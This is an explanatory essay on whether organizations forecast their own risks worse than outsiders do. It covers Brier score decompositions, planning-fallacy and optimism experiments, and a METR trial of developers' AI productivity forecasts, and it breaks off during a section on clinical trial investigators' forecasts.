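# Do forecasters predict risks to their own organizations worse than external risks?

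## The question and how forecasts are compared

People who plan work usually expect it to go better than it does. Forecasting research has described this habit in scientists, writers and engineers for decades. But these people also know things about their work that outsiders don't. When an organization estimates the risks of its own operations, optimism tends to make its forecasts less accurate, while inside knowledge tends to make them more accurate.

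The answer matters to anyone who relies on an organization's forecasts about itself. Banks lend on the basis of borrowers' own sales forecasts, and governments read AI companies' estimates of the harm their own models could do. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether people who study dangers to the whole world can foresee trouble in their own affairs. Most of the research concerns deadlines, sales and targets. There is less evidence on disasters, and findings about missed deadlines may not apply to them.

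Take a chemical company that puts two questions to its staff in January. What is the chance of a serious accident at our main plant this year? What is the chance of one at our rival's plant, which is just as old and makes the same product? The main plant is a case of own-organization risk: the chance of a bad outcome for, or caused by, the organization the forecaster belongs to. The rival's plant comes close to external risk, the chance of a bad outcome for which the forecaster's organization is not responsible and in which it has no special stake. (Only close, since a rival's accident might bring the company new customers.)

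Suppose the staff answer 1% for their own plant and 5% for the rival's. The difference may reflect self-flattery, or it may be correct, perhaps because the company replaced its valves last year and the rival did not. One pair of answers cannot show which. Even a thousand pairs would not clarify what a critic of such forecasts is claiming. People often conflate three claims.

1. Own-organization forecasts are too favourable. Across many plants and years, accidents happen more often than the staff said they would. This is optimism bias.
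2. People forecast own-organization risks less accurately than they forecast external risks.
3. Insiders forecast own-organization risks less accurately than outsiders forecast the same events.

None of these claims implies another. The staff might be too optimistic about their own plant, or judge it less accurately than the rival's, and still judge it better than anybody else can. A finding that managers overrun their schedules supports only the claim about optimism, though writers often cite it for all three. A regulator deciding whose estimate to use needs only the comparison with outsiders.

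### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) use a papal election to show that a forecaster can have perfect calibration without any discrimination. Someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance does this, since one in a hundred becomes pope. Another forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Most people would prefer this second forecast, even though its calibration is worse because one in five of the front-runners was elected rather than one in ten.

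The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.8 squared, or 0.64, if it does not happen and 0.2 squared, or 0.04, if it does. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. On the papal election, the forecaster who treats all cardinals alike scores 0.0099 and the one with front-runners scores 0.0085. The Brier score therefore rates the second forecaster as better, which matches common sense, while calibration alone does not.

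To see where a bad score comes from, one can take it apart. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the classic way of doing so. With the signs arranged so that lower is better, it reads:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures discrimination, which is how well the forecaster sorted events into groups that differed in frequency. Reliability measures poor calibration, so despite its name, a higher value is worse. It is the average squared distance between the probability stated for a group and the frequency in that group.

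For example, suppose an optimistic but well-informed manager forecasts whether 100 projects will finish on time, giving fifty of them a 90% chance and the other fifty 70%. In the first group 70% finish on time, and in the second 50% do. Overall 60% succeed, so uncertainty is 0.24. The manager correctly identified which group was more likely to succeed, and this resolution lowers the score by 0.01. But every forecast was 20 points too high, which raises the score by 0.04, to 0.27. An outsider who knew only that 60% of such projects succeed, and forecast 60% every time, would get a better score of 0.24. Subtracting 20 points from each of the manager's forecasts would remove the penalty for optimism and bring the score down to 0.23, better than the outsider's.

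A newer decomposition, in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), more cleanly separates bias (systematic over- or underestimation), information (knowledge that bears on the outcome) and noise (variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome). The paper illustrates these with forecasters who state the chance that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with no information should say 25%, and scores 0.19 on average. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 0% or 50%, and averages 0.125. A biased forecaster who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and averages 0.20. A noisy forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first toss and also says 0% or 50%, so looks as decisive as the informed forecaster but averages 0.25.

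Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a tournament on world events that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for the European Union. Removing all noise would have cut the comparison group's Brier score by roughly half, removing bias would have cut it by about a quarter, and perfect information would have removed the remaining quarter. These proportions are a useful baseline for external risk, since almost none of the forecasters could have had a stake in Serbia's candidacy. For risks to a forecaster's own organization, bias would probably account for a larger share of the error and missing information for a smaller one, but this can't be confirmed from the tournament. The total Brier score also doesn't show how much noise, bias and missing information each contribute. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape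 LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same decomposition on language models trained with different scoring rules and found that similar gains in the Brier score came from quite different combinations of the three.

### When the biased forecaster is the better one

The same point is simplest for forecasts of quantities rather than probabilities. Bias is the average error, and spread (the standard deviation) is how widely the errors scatter around that average. The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the spread squared.

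Suppose the chemical plant is due for an overhaul, and people forecast how many days it will take. An insider who knows the crew and the state of the pipes underestimates by 15 days on average, and the insider's errors have a standard deviation of 10 days. The mean squared error is 225 + 100 = 325. An outsider who knows little has no bias but a standard deviation of 20 days, which gives 400. The insider is therefore the better forecaster despite the bias. If the insider's bias were 20 days, the error would be 400 + 100 = 500 and the outsider would do better. The two would do equally well if the bias were about 17 days. So even strong evidence that insiders are optimistic can't show that outsiders forecast better without some measure of how much the outsiders' errors vary.

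It also matters how many people one asks. Averaging several forecasts cancels independent errors and leaves a shared bias exactly where it was. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the average of twelve independent judgments carries 0.29 times the noise of a single one. Apply this to the overhaul. Four insiders who all share the 15-day bias have an average with a mean squared error of 225 + 25 = 250, while four unbiased outsiders get down to 100. A company could be right to trust one insider over one outsider, and right again to trust four outsiders over four insiders. (The outsiders' errors have to be independent. Four consultants who have all read the same press release are closer to one consultant.)

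Bias is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge, which favours the insider. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts' estimates of company earnings, argues that systematic bias is easy to observe and correct, unlike other kinds of error, and so treats the widespread bias it found among analysts as surprising. If the insider's forecasts are known to run 15 days short, adding 15 days reduces their error from 325 to 100. No similar adjustment can make up for the outsider's lack of knowledge about the pipes. But correcting bias requires a track record, so a company that has overhauled its plant thirty times can correct its overhaul forecasts, while one that has never had an explosion can't do the same for its explosion forecasts.

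Rare disasters also make forecasters hard to compare, because squared errors on small probabilities are tiny. If the true chance of an accident is 5% a year, a forecaster who says 5% can expect a Brier score of 0.0475. Staff who say 1%, and so understate the danger fivefold, can expect 0.0491. By MacKay's formula for comparing two forecasters, it would take about 475 plant-years of forecasts for that gap to reach two standard deviations. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, separates them better, because the same understatement worsens it by about a fifth, against 3% for the Brier score. Simply counting accidents can show that an industry is too optimistic long before either score can show that its forecasts are worse than someone else's. If the true chance really were 1%, five or more accidents in 100 plant-years would occur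 only about once in three hundred tries.

### Why insiders might do worse, or better

The oldest account of the error attributes it to what forecasters pay attention to. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what is known about how similar cases turned out. Psychologists now call a forecast built from the details of the case the inside view, and one built from similar cases the outside view. The outside view uses the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a set of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky held that people rely on the details even when these are scanty and unreliable. This leads to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time or cost of their own task even though they know that similar tasks overran.

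Details can make people optimistic because each possible disturbance is unlikely and so seems safe to ignore. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent conditions, each 95% certain, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. People are bad at doing this multiplication intuitively, and the safety margin that a cautious planner adds tends to stay too close to the first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky add that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can hide the relevance of base rates. If they are right, insiders' extra knowledge contributes to their forecasting errors.

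The best-known illustration comes from Kahneman, who describes in *Daniel Kahneman*, a book excerpt in the *McKinsey Quarterly*, how he assembled a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down privately when they would have a finished draft of the textbook. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from a comparable point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on regardless, and the book took eight years.

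Kahneman himself says that the close match was "surely a fluke", and one story told by its own protagonist proves little. But it illustrates that the outside view is a method that insiders can use too. Fox was an insider who knew the base rate, yet his private estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's until somebody asked him the right question. An outside consultant who spends a month immersed in the company's plans may well abandon the outside view. Knowing the base rate also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In the version of the story that *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, nobody at the meeting disputed that Fox's statistics were relevant, but nobody acted on them.

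Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), applied the argument to organizations. Decision makers treat each problem as unique, which makes their forecasts too bold because they anchor on plans and scenarios. It also makes their choices too timid, because managers who look at each gamble alone miss how risks even out over many gambles. On this account, knowing the safety systems one by one is enough to make the staff of our chemical company underestimate their plant's risks, even if they have no desire to think well of it.

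The rival explanation, which most people think of first, is that staff believe their plant is safe because they want it to be. The evidence for this motivated belief is weaker than its popularity suggests. Much of it comes from studies in which most people rate their own risk as lower than the average person's. *A Primer on Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of that literature, calls the pattern commonplace and traces it to a variety of causes. But most people can be below average without anyone being mistaken. Suppose that 90 of 100 plants have a 2% yearly chance of an accident and the other 10 have a 32% chance. The average is 5%, so 90 managers can truthfully say that their plant is safer than average. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that unbiased answers can, for purely statistical reasons, produce the data that psychologists had read as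 optimism. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, then looked for a motivational bias, and their subtitle describes the search as unsuccessful.

Unequal knowledge can also lead people to rate their own risks as lower than others'. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, start from the fact that people usually know more about themselves than about others. Somebody who has never had a suicidal thought knows this about himself but cannot be sure of it in others, so even without vanity he rates his own risk as lower than theirs. The chemical staff who know that their own valves are sound, and can only guess at the rival's, are in the same position. The same reasoning explains why people rate themselves below average at juggling, or in their chances of living past 100, which is hard to explain if people always flatter themselves.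 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, add that overestimating one's performance and overrating oneself against others are separate errors that can run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but believe that others did better.

*Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism* attributes the pattern to people thinking hard about their own chances and too little about everyone else's. Such people would think themselves less exposed than average to rare misfortunes and more exposed than average to common ones. This would explain optimism about serious accidents, which are rare, but not about late projects, which are common. Overruns therefore provide a rough test. If planners believe that they, unlike other planners, will finish on time, something besides this uneven attention must be contributing, and motivated belief is again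 a possible cause.

Strategic misreporting is deliberate. The forecaster states a lower or higher risk than they believe because they benefit from doing so. A plant manager who wants a permit might state a risk of 1% while believing it is 4%. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has an incentive to overstate the risk of poor sales by forecasting low. Even forecasters competing only for a score do this. MacKay recalls leading his department's football forecasting tournament with a few games to go and submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. Satopää and colleagues suspect, though they say they cannot be sure, that the best forecasters in the intelligence tournament sometimes stated 0.5% while believing 5%, because such events happened so rarely that the gamble usually improved their scores. Few companies pay managers in proportion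 to a proper score, such as the Brier score, which forecasters optimize, on average, by stating what they believe. MacKay concludes that paying bonuses this way does not encourage misreporting, whereas a bonus for passing a threshold does.

These causes can combine. Lovallo and Kahneman, writing about executives who propose large investments, blame both cognitive biases and organizational pressures. A manager who has to promise a low figure in public may well come to believe it.

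The information advantage, which is the relevant knowledge that insiders have and outsiders lack, counteracts all of them. For example, the night shift knows which alarm everybody ignores. If this effect dominates, insiders will discriminate better than outsiders, especially over short horizons and on matters that leave no public trace. Outsiders can also have the advantage. An insurer that covers two hundred plants knows the base rate of accidents better than the owner of any one plant.

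In principle, researchers could tell the explanations apart by varying how they collect forecasts. They could ask the staff again anonymously. If the staff's risk estimates rise, they had been misreporting. Researchers could also ask the staff how often plants of this type have accidents before asking about their own plant. If the answer then moves towards the base rate, the inside view was at fault. A third test is to give the safety file to an engineer with no connection to the company. If the engineer becomes as optimistic as the staff, neither wishful thinking nor incentives can be the reason. If optimism grows with the size of a forecaster's shareholding, even in anonymous answers, that points to motivated belief.

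### Why a fair comparison is hard

Questions about a forecaster's own organization and questions about external events are seldom equally difficult, and the Brier score, where lower is better, depends heavily on difficulty. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b, and always states it, expects a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events as uncertain as a coin toss and 0.0475 for accidents with a 5% yearly chance. Suppose the staff score 0.20 on their own deadlines, which are as uncertain as a coin toss, and 0.05 on accidents at other companies, which have a 5% yearly chance. They have done better than the base rate on the deadlines and slightly worse on the accidents, even though their accident score is lower. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a set of 100 questions, half of them coin tosses and half rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare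 event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One with moderate skill on the coin tosses and none on the rare events scores about 0.1, which is better. A company whose staff could foresee every disaster might therefore rank below one whose staff were fairly good at predicting quarterly sales.

Statisticians have only partial remedies. One is to divide a forecaster's score by the score of someone who knows only the base rate, but this also stretches the differences in skill, and MacKay concludes that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments". Another is to compare forecasters with each other. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of the eleven preceding forecasts on the same question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar adjustment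 that subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, used it until March 2026. Both adjustments work well for elections, but most questions about a forecaster's own organization have no crowd score to subtract, because hardly anybody outside a company has an opinion on, for example, whether its plant overhaul will finish in June.

The cleanest design would have the staff of both chemical companies forecast both plants. Each plant would then have an insider's and an outsider's forecast of the same event, so neither the difficulty of the question nor the general ability of either staff could bias the comparison. The design would also need several hundred questions with clear answers, and few organizations ask themselves that many. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points still has a 16%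 chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

Even with that design, people can influence the outcomes they forecast for their own organizations, and no scoring rule can correct for this. A team that has forecast a June finish can work weekends to meet the date, or drop a feature and declare the job done, but it has no such influence over an external event like Serbia's candidacy. Own-organization forecasts therefore come true partly because of the team's own actions, which makes them look more accurate than the underlying judgment deserves.

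A useful warning can score badly because people act on it. Suppose an engineer gives an 80% chance of a serious leak this year. Management believes her, shuts the line down and replaces the valves, and nothing leaks. Her Brier score is 0.64, while a colleague who said 5% scores 0.0025 (lower is better). Yet her forecast may have been the most valuable one anybody at the company made. To judge the two fairly, we would have to know what would have happened if management had ignored her. A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a leak if the company changes nothing, addresses the right question, but it can't be scored once the company changes something. Scored records will therefore tend to undervalue insiders in the organizations that act on their warnings.

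Finally, inquiries usually follow accidents, which can make forecasters look more complacent than they were. Suppose the staff at each of 1,000 plants put the chance of an accident at 1%, and they are right, so ten plants have accidents. At each of the ten, investigators find a workforce that thought an accident very unlikely and a few memos that look like warnings in hindsight. All ten workforces will seem complacent, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated across the whole group. The other 990 plants may have just as many such memos, but nobody opens an inquiry into them. Selection can also make optimists look more accurate than they are. Paleka and colleagues point out that a company that shuts down drops out of the news, so people who later write forecasting questions from news reports will rarely ask about it. Those questions cover too many surviving companies, and an optimist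 will score better on them than on the full list of companies that existed at the start.

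## Experiments on predictions about oneself and about others

Psychologists can come closer to a fair comparison than a company can, because they can ask both the person who will bring about an event and an observer to forecast it. The events are usually small, such as handing in an essay or giving to charity.

### Finishing on time

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies with students. In the first, 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis gave an interviewer their best estimate of when they would submit it, and a second date that assumed everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when they submitted. Only 11 met their best estimate, and only 18 met the worst-case date.

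The next three studies found the same optimism on shorter tasks.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Project outside school (fixing a bicycle, for example) | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School assignment, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

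The averages leave out people who had still not finished when the researchers stopped counting, so they understate the delays.

In their second study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students had given dates they didn't believe, either to look diligent or out of hope. They told half of the students that their forecasts would be checked for accuracy, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. The students also said how sure they were of finishing their school project by the predicted time. Their average answer was 74%, but only 37% finished by then, so their probabilities were badly calibrated as well.

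Of the 62 students whose school project had a deadline, 81% still met it. On average, the work was due in about 13 days, and the students expected to finish in 6 but took 11. A company could also be far too optimistic about its internal schedule and still deliver to its customer on the agreed day. How often people overrun their own plans is therefore a weaker guide than it seems to how often they let others down.

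To see where the optimism came from, the researchers had 78 students say their thoughts aloud as they made a forecast. On average, 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work and 3% were about what might go wrong. Only 7% were about past experience, and nearly all of those were about past successes. Kahneman and Tversky's account of the inside view predicts this pattern. But the students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time, although so few mentioned it that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

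In the fourth study, students preparing to do the computer tutorial reported that they usually finished such work about a day before it was due. Having some of them recall this just before forecasting made no significant difference. The bias disappeared only among students who also worked out the date their usual habit implied and described a plausible way they might finish then. Their average prediction, 7.0 days, matched the average time they took, but their individual forecasts were still off by about two days on average, as were the other students', because some had become too pessimistic.

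The thesis forecasts show the same thing. The worst-case dates had much less bias than the best estimates but missed by slightly more on average, 23.2 days against 22.6. Most students had been only a few days out and a few were very late, so adding three weeks to every forecast would have made many good ones worse. It would still have reduced the mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. Correcting a known bias helps most when the errors are all about the same size.

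In the fifth study, observers forecast the same events. The observers, another 123 students, each received a file on one of 41 people who had done the tutorial without any prompting about their past. The file gave the person's deadline and own forecast, along with their thoughts while forecasting, their memories of earlier assignments, or both. The people doing the tutorial had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers' average error was larger, at 2.7 days against 1.8, though the difference could be due to chance.

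So the observers were not optimistic, but they were no more accurate than the people doing the work. They were also better informed than many outsiders, since they had seen the insider's own forecast. Nearly half of them mentioned the person's record, while almost none of the people doing the work did. The record turned out to be a poor guide, because people finished this tutorial much earlier than they said they finished similar work. Taking the outside view only helps if the earlier cases are similar. The record can't fully explain the observers' pessimism, though, because those who saw only the person's thoughts and plans still predicted 8.0 days. Observers also thought about possible obstacles far more often than the people doing the work did.

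Later studies have repeatedly found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take. *Backward planning* lists examples from personal, academic and paid work. The finding that observers tend to be too pessimistic is less certain. Buehler and colleagues themselves expected it to reverse whenever a task takes people longer than earlier ones did.

### Doing the right thing

People may also misjudge how well they will behave. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning asked Cornell University students about a charity's upcoming daffodil sale. About 83% said they would buy at least one daffodil, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to do so. When the sale took place, 43% did. The students overestimated their own generosity by 40 percentage points and their peers' by 13.

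A yes-or-no question can make honest people look biased. Someone with a 55% chance of buying a daffodil would reasonably answer yes. If 83% of students each had at least an even chance, about 42% or more would be expected to buy one, and 43% did. So the daffodil result could, in principle, have come from students who judged themselves correctly.

Another of Epley and Dunning's studies asked about amounts of money, so rounding a probability up to "yes" can't explain its results. Students imagined receiving $5 for taking part in an experiment and being able to give some of it to charity. They predicted that they would give $2.44 on average and that their peers would give $1.83. Students who actually had the money gave $1.53.

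Epley and Dunning attributed the difference partly to how people use base rates. When students learned what other people had actually given, they revised their predictions about their peers but hardly changed their predictions about themselves. The Psychologist (2014), the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the same pattern for cooperating in an experiment and voting in an election, and concludes that people are "much better social psychologists than self-psychologists".

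In *Why and When Peer Prediction Is Superior to Self-Prediction*, Helzer and Dunning (2012) examined when peers predict a person's results better than the person does. Students predicting their own exam results gave a lot of weight to the score they were aiming for, while students predicting someone else's gave more weight to that person's earlier scores. Peers should therefore do best when they know the person's earlier scores and the person is aiming well above them. A peer who doesn't know those scores loses much of this advantage.

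But people do know something about themselves that their peers don't. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning separated bias from discrimination. People's predictions about themselves were more biased, but they better distinguished those who would do the good deed from those who wouldn't. Predictions about peers were fairly close to the group's average but less informative about any particular person.

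The daffodil sale illustrates why both matter. Suppose that everyone who bought a flower had said they would. Treating each student's answer as a certain yes or no gives a Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better. Ignoring the answers and giving every student a 43% chance scores about 0.25. The best of the three forecasts, at 0.21, uses the students' answers but adjusts for how often they are wrong, giving a 52% chance to those who said they would buy, because only 52% of them did, and 0% to everyone else.

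### Comparing one's own risk with the average

Checking people's predictions about whether they will have a heart attack could take forty years. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, avoided this wait by comparing people's answers with each other. He asked 258 college students to estimate how much their own chances of 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. In the usual version of the method, people rate their chances from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). If everyone judges correctly, the answers should average zero, because the average of everyone's risk is the average risk. Weinstein's students rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones.

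Most people can truthfully have a below-average risk, as the example of the 100 plants showed. This wouldn't matter if the few people at high risk could circle a number large enough to balance the rest. Harris and Hahn pointed out that the scale doesn't let them. Harris and colleagues illustrate the argument with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Imagine people who know for certain whether they will get it. The 6% who will get it circle +3, and the other 94% might circle −1. The average is then

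0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would read this as optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. The unlucky 6% would have to circle a number close to 16 to bring the average to zero.

Small samples add to the problem because they are more likely to include too few people who will develop the disease than too many. In a random sample of 100 people, the chance of including fewer than six such people is 44%, and the chance of including more than six is 39%. If the sample contains five, the average falls to −0.8. This would happen even on a scale without limits.

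People can also look optimistic about their own risks because of honest errors about how common an event is. They tend to overestimate rare events, since a guess about a 5% risk can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Suppose that 5% of chemical plants will have an accident. Of those plants, 40% have corroded valves, compared with 10% of the others, and every manager knows this. But the managers all believe that 20% of plants will have an accident. By Bayes' theorem, managers whose plants have corroded valves should put their own risk at 50%, and the rest should put it at 14%. Only 11.5% of plants have corroded valves, so the managers' estimates for their own plants average 18.4%. The managers look optimistic because this is below the 20% they state for the industry, but it is nearly four times the true average of 5%.

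These effects should appear for any rare event, including a welcome one, whereas people who flatter themselves should rate their chances of rare good fortune as above average. Harris and colleagues tested this with 102 students at Cardiff University, who rated their chances of experiencing 40 events, compared with the average, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students thought they were less likely than average to suffer misfortunes (−0.32) and also less likely to enjoy good fortune (−0.46). They rated their chances of marrying a millionaire at −1.52 and of being injured in a road accident at +0.41. The perceived frequency of an event explained 58% of the variation in ratings between events, and its desirability explained none of the rest.

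The researchers also ran two experiments in which some participants received £5 and judged their chance of losing it in a game. The player would draw four times from a bag of six counters, one of them red, putting the counter back each time, and would lose the £5 if the red counter came up at least once. Other participants judged the same game for somebody else. Participants did not rate their own chance of losing lower than others rated somebody else's in either experiment, and they rated it higher in the second.

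The true chance of drawing the red counter is about 52%. In the first of these experiments, the average estimate was 46% when money was at stake and 37% when it wasn't. Participants underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would happen, both for themselves and for other people.

Defenders of unrealistic optimism have replied that the statistical effects may be too small to matter, and that the criticism applies only to studies that compare people with the average. Harris and colleagues accept the second point but note that most of the research uses this method. The Cardiff results are hard to explain if the statistical effects are that small, though Kruger and Burrus's account, in which people think too little about everyone else's chances, would also fit those results.

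Replications haven't resolved the dispute, because a statistical artefact will also replicate, and people who take precautions really do have a lower risk than the average person. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that in 2020 Chan and Feldman successfully replicated a 1984 study by Weinstein, though with a weaker effect of 0.40 standard deviations. A COVID-19 study of more than 8,600 people, *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, found an effect of 0.80 standard deviations for catching the virus and 0.35 for becoming seriously ill, partly because people felt they had more control over infection than over how ill they became.

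Other researchers ask people to estimate a risk, tell them the true base rate and then ask again. People often revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Critics suspect that this is another statistical artefact, and one team found the same asymmetry for neutral events, where the news is neither good nor bad. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (Garrett and Sharot, 2023) reports that this result did not replicate, so motivated belief remains a possible explanation.

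Better evidence for motivated belief comes from a study of people returning to their workplaces during the pandemic. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, whose abstract Lewis (2024) reprints in *Guesstimates*, compared survey answers that workers gave at different times before a return date set by somebody else. Workers became relatively more optimistic about the added risk of infection at work as the date approached. The limits of a rating scale don't obviously explain this change. The workers were judging a danger in their own organization, but it was a danger to themselves, and they may have had little say over it.

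### Reasoning about a friend's problems

People often seem to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this pattern after the biblical King Solomon, who was famous for advising others but managed his own life badly. They asked 104 students in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. The students then thought about how the relationship would develop and answered questions intended to measure wise reasoning, such as how important it was to get more information and how many outcomes they could see. Those thinking about a friend scored about one standard deviation higher.

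A second experiment, with 120 students, varied the point of view. Students who thought about their own situation using "I" and "me" averaged −0.58 on the combined scale, while those who used their own name and third-person pronouns averaged 0.15. Students who thought about a friend averaged 0.20 or 0.35, depending on the pronouns, and did not differ statistically significantly from those who used their own name. The abstract of *Exploring Solomon's paradox* also reports a third experiment, which found effects of similar size in adults aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, so experience didn't seem to remove the asymmetry.

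There is little evidence from replications. Frank and MacDonald (2018) reanalysed the original data from the second experiment and found that the original researchers had left out five participants without reporting it. With those researchers' help and software, they could reproduce the published figures, which shows that the calculations were sound but doesn't test the finding on new people. A later study by Wentao Xu and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *New study examines the psychological mechanisms underlying Solomon's paradox*, did test it on new people. Its 399 online participants thought about a real relationship that was going badly, either their own or a friend's, and again reasoned more wisely about the friend's.

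Even if the effect is reliable, it is only indirect evidence about forecasting. Participants in the original experiments did not state probabilities, and the infidelity was imaginary, so there was no outcome to check. Some of the gap may also be reasonable, because people know more about their own relationship than about a friend's and so need less further information. The question about possible outcomes is the most relevant to forecasting, because someone who sees only one way events could unfold is likely to put too much confidence in it.

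### Software developers and their AI tools

A more recent experiment involved professionals doing their normal work and also collected forecasts from outside experts. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR then chose at random whether they could use AI tools.

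Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. One reason may be that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct way to notice the slowdown, whereas a student who finishes an essay late can tell from the date.

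Outsiders with relevant expertise did worse than the developers, whose own forecasts were much too favourable. Economists forecast a 39% saving and machine-learning experts forecast 38%. Measured against the 19% slowdown, the developers missed by 43 percentage points, the economists by 58 and the machine-learning experts by 57. The comparison rests on a single average effect, which the trial could only place between a 2% and a 39% slowdown, but the developers' forecasts were closer than the experts' for any value in that range. The experts may also have been taking something like an outside view, since earlier trials on simpler programming tasks had found large savings.

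The trial is evidence about how people judged their own work in early 2025, not about the AI tools that programmers use now. In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up that began in August 2025. It estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, although neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR considered both estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

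### From small tasks to organizations

Apart from the developers and the workers in the pandemic survey, most participants in these studies were students making forecasts about their own lives. An organization's forecast usually passes through several people, some of whom stand to gain from a particular answer. This could reduce the bias if a colleague from another department asks how long the last project took, or increase it if nobody wants to be the one to delay the launch. The closest earlier research Buehler and colleagues found was a 1970 study of engineers who consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. Teams made those forecasts, and Buehler and colleagues note that groups often reach more extreme judgments than individuals.

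The deadline experiments are harder to apply to explosions. Students can be made to use their record of past essays when they predict, but few plants have a record of past explosions. The experiments also measured errors in days, which reveals little about whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. Experiments on near misses, in which people judge an operation that narrowly escaped disaster, address that problem more directly.

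Epley and Dunning's results may carry over more directly, because forecasts of disaster often assume that people will behave well. When a company puts the chance of a serious leak at 1%, it may be assuming that its managers would stop production at the first warning, even in the last week of a bad quarter. That assumption resembles a student's prediction about giving away part of $5, but with far more money at stake. None of these experiments tested whether managers overestimate themselves in the same way, but it would be reasonable to ask how often managers at similar plants have stopped production after a warning.

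## Forecasts by people running projects and clinical trials

Clinical trials have budgets, staff and public plans, so forecasts by trial leaders resemble company forecasts more closely than students' forecasts do. Researchers register most trials in a public database with a target number of patients and a completion date, so anyone can later check whether a trial met them.

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) emailed the principal investigators (the researchers in charge) of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 (16.7%) replied. Each stated the probability of three events for one of their own trials: that the main result would be statistically significant in the treatment's favour, that the trial would recruit all the patients it had planned for, and that it would close by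 the date first registered. By June 2019, the team could check 104 main results, 281 recruitment totals and 536 completion dates.

| | Favourable main result | Full recruitment | On-time completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Investigators' Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Score for always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
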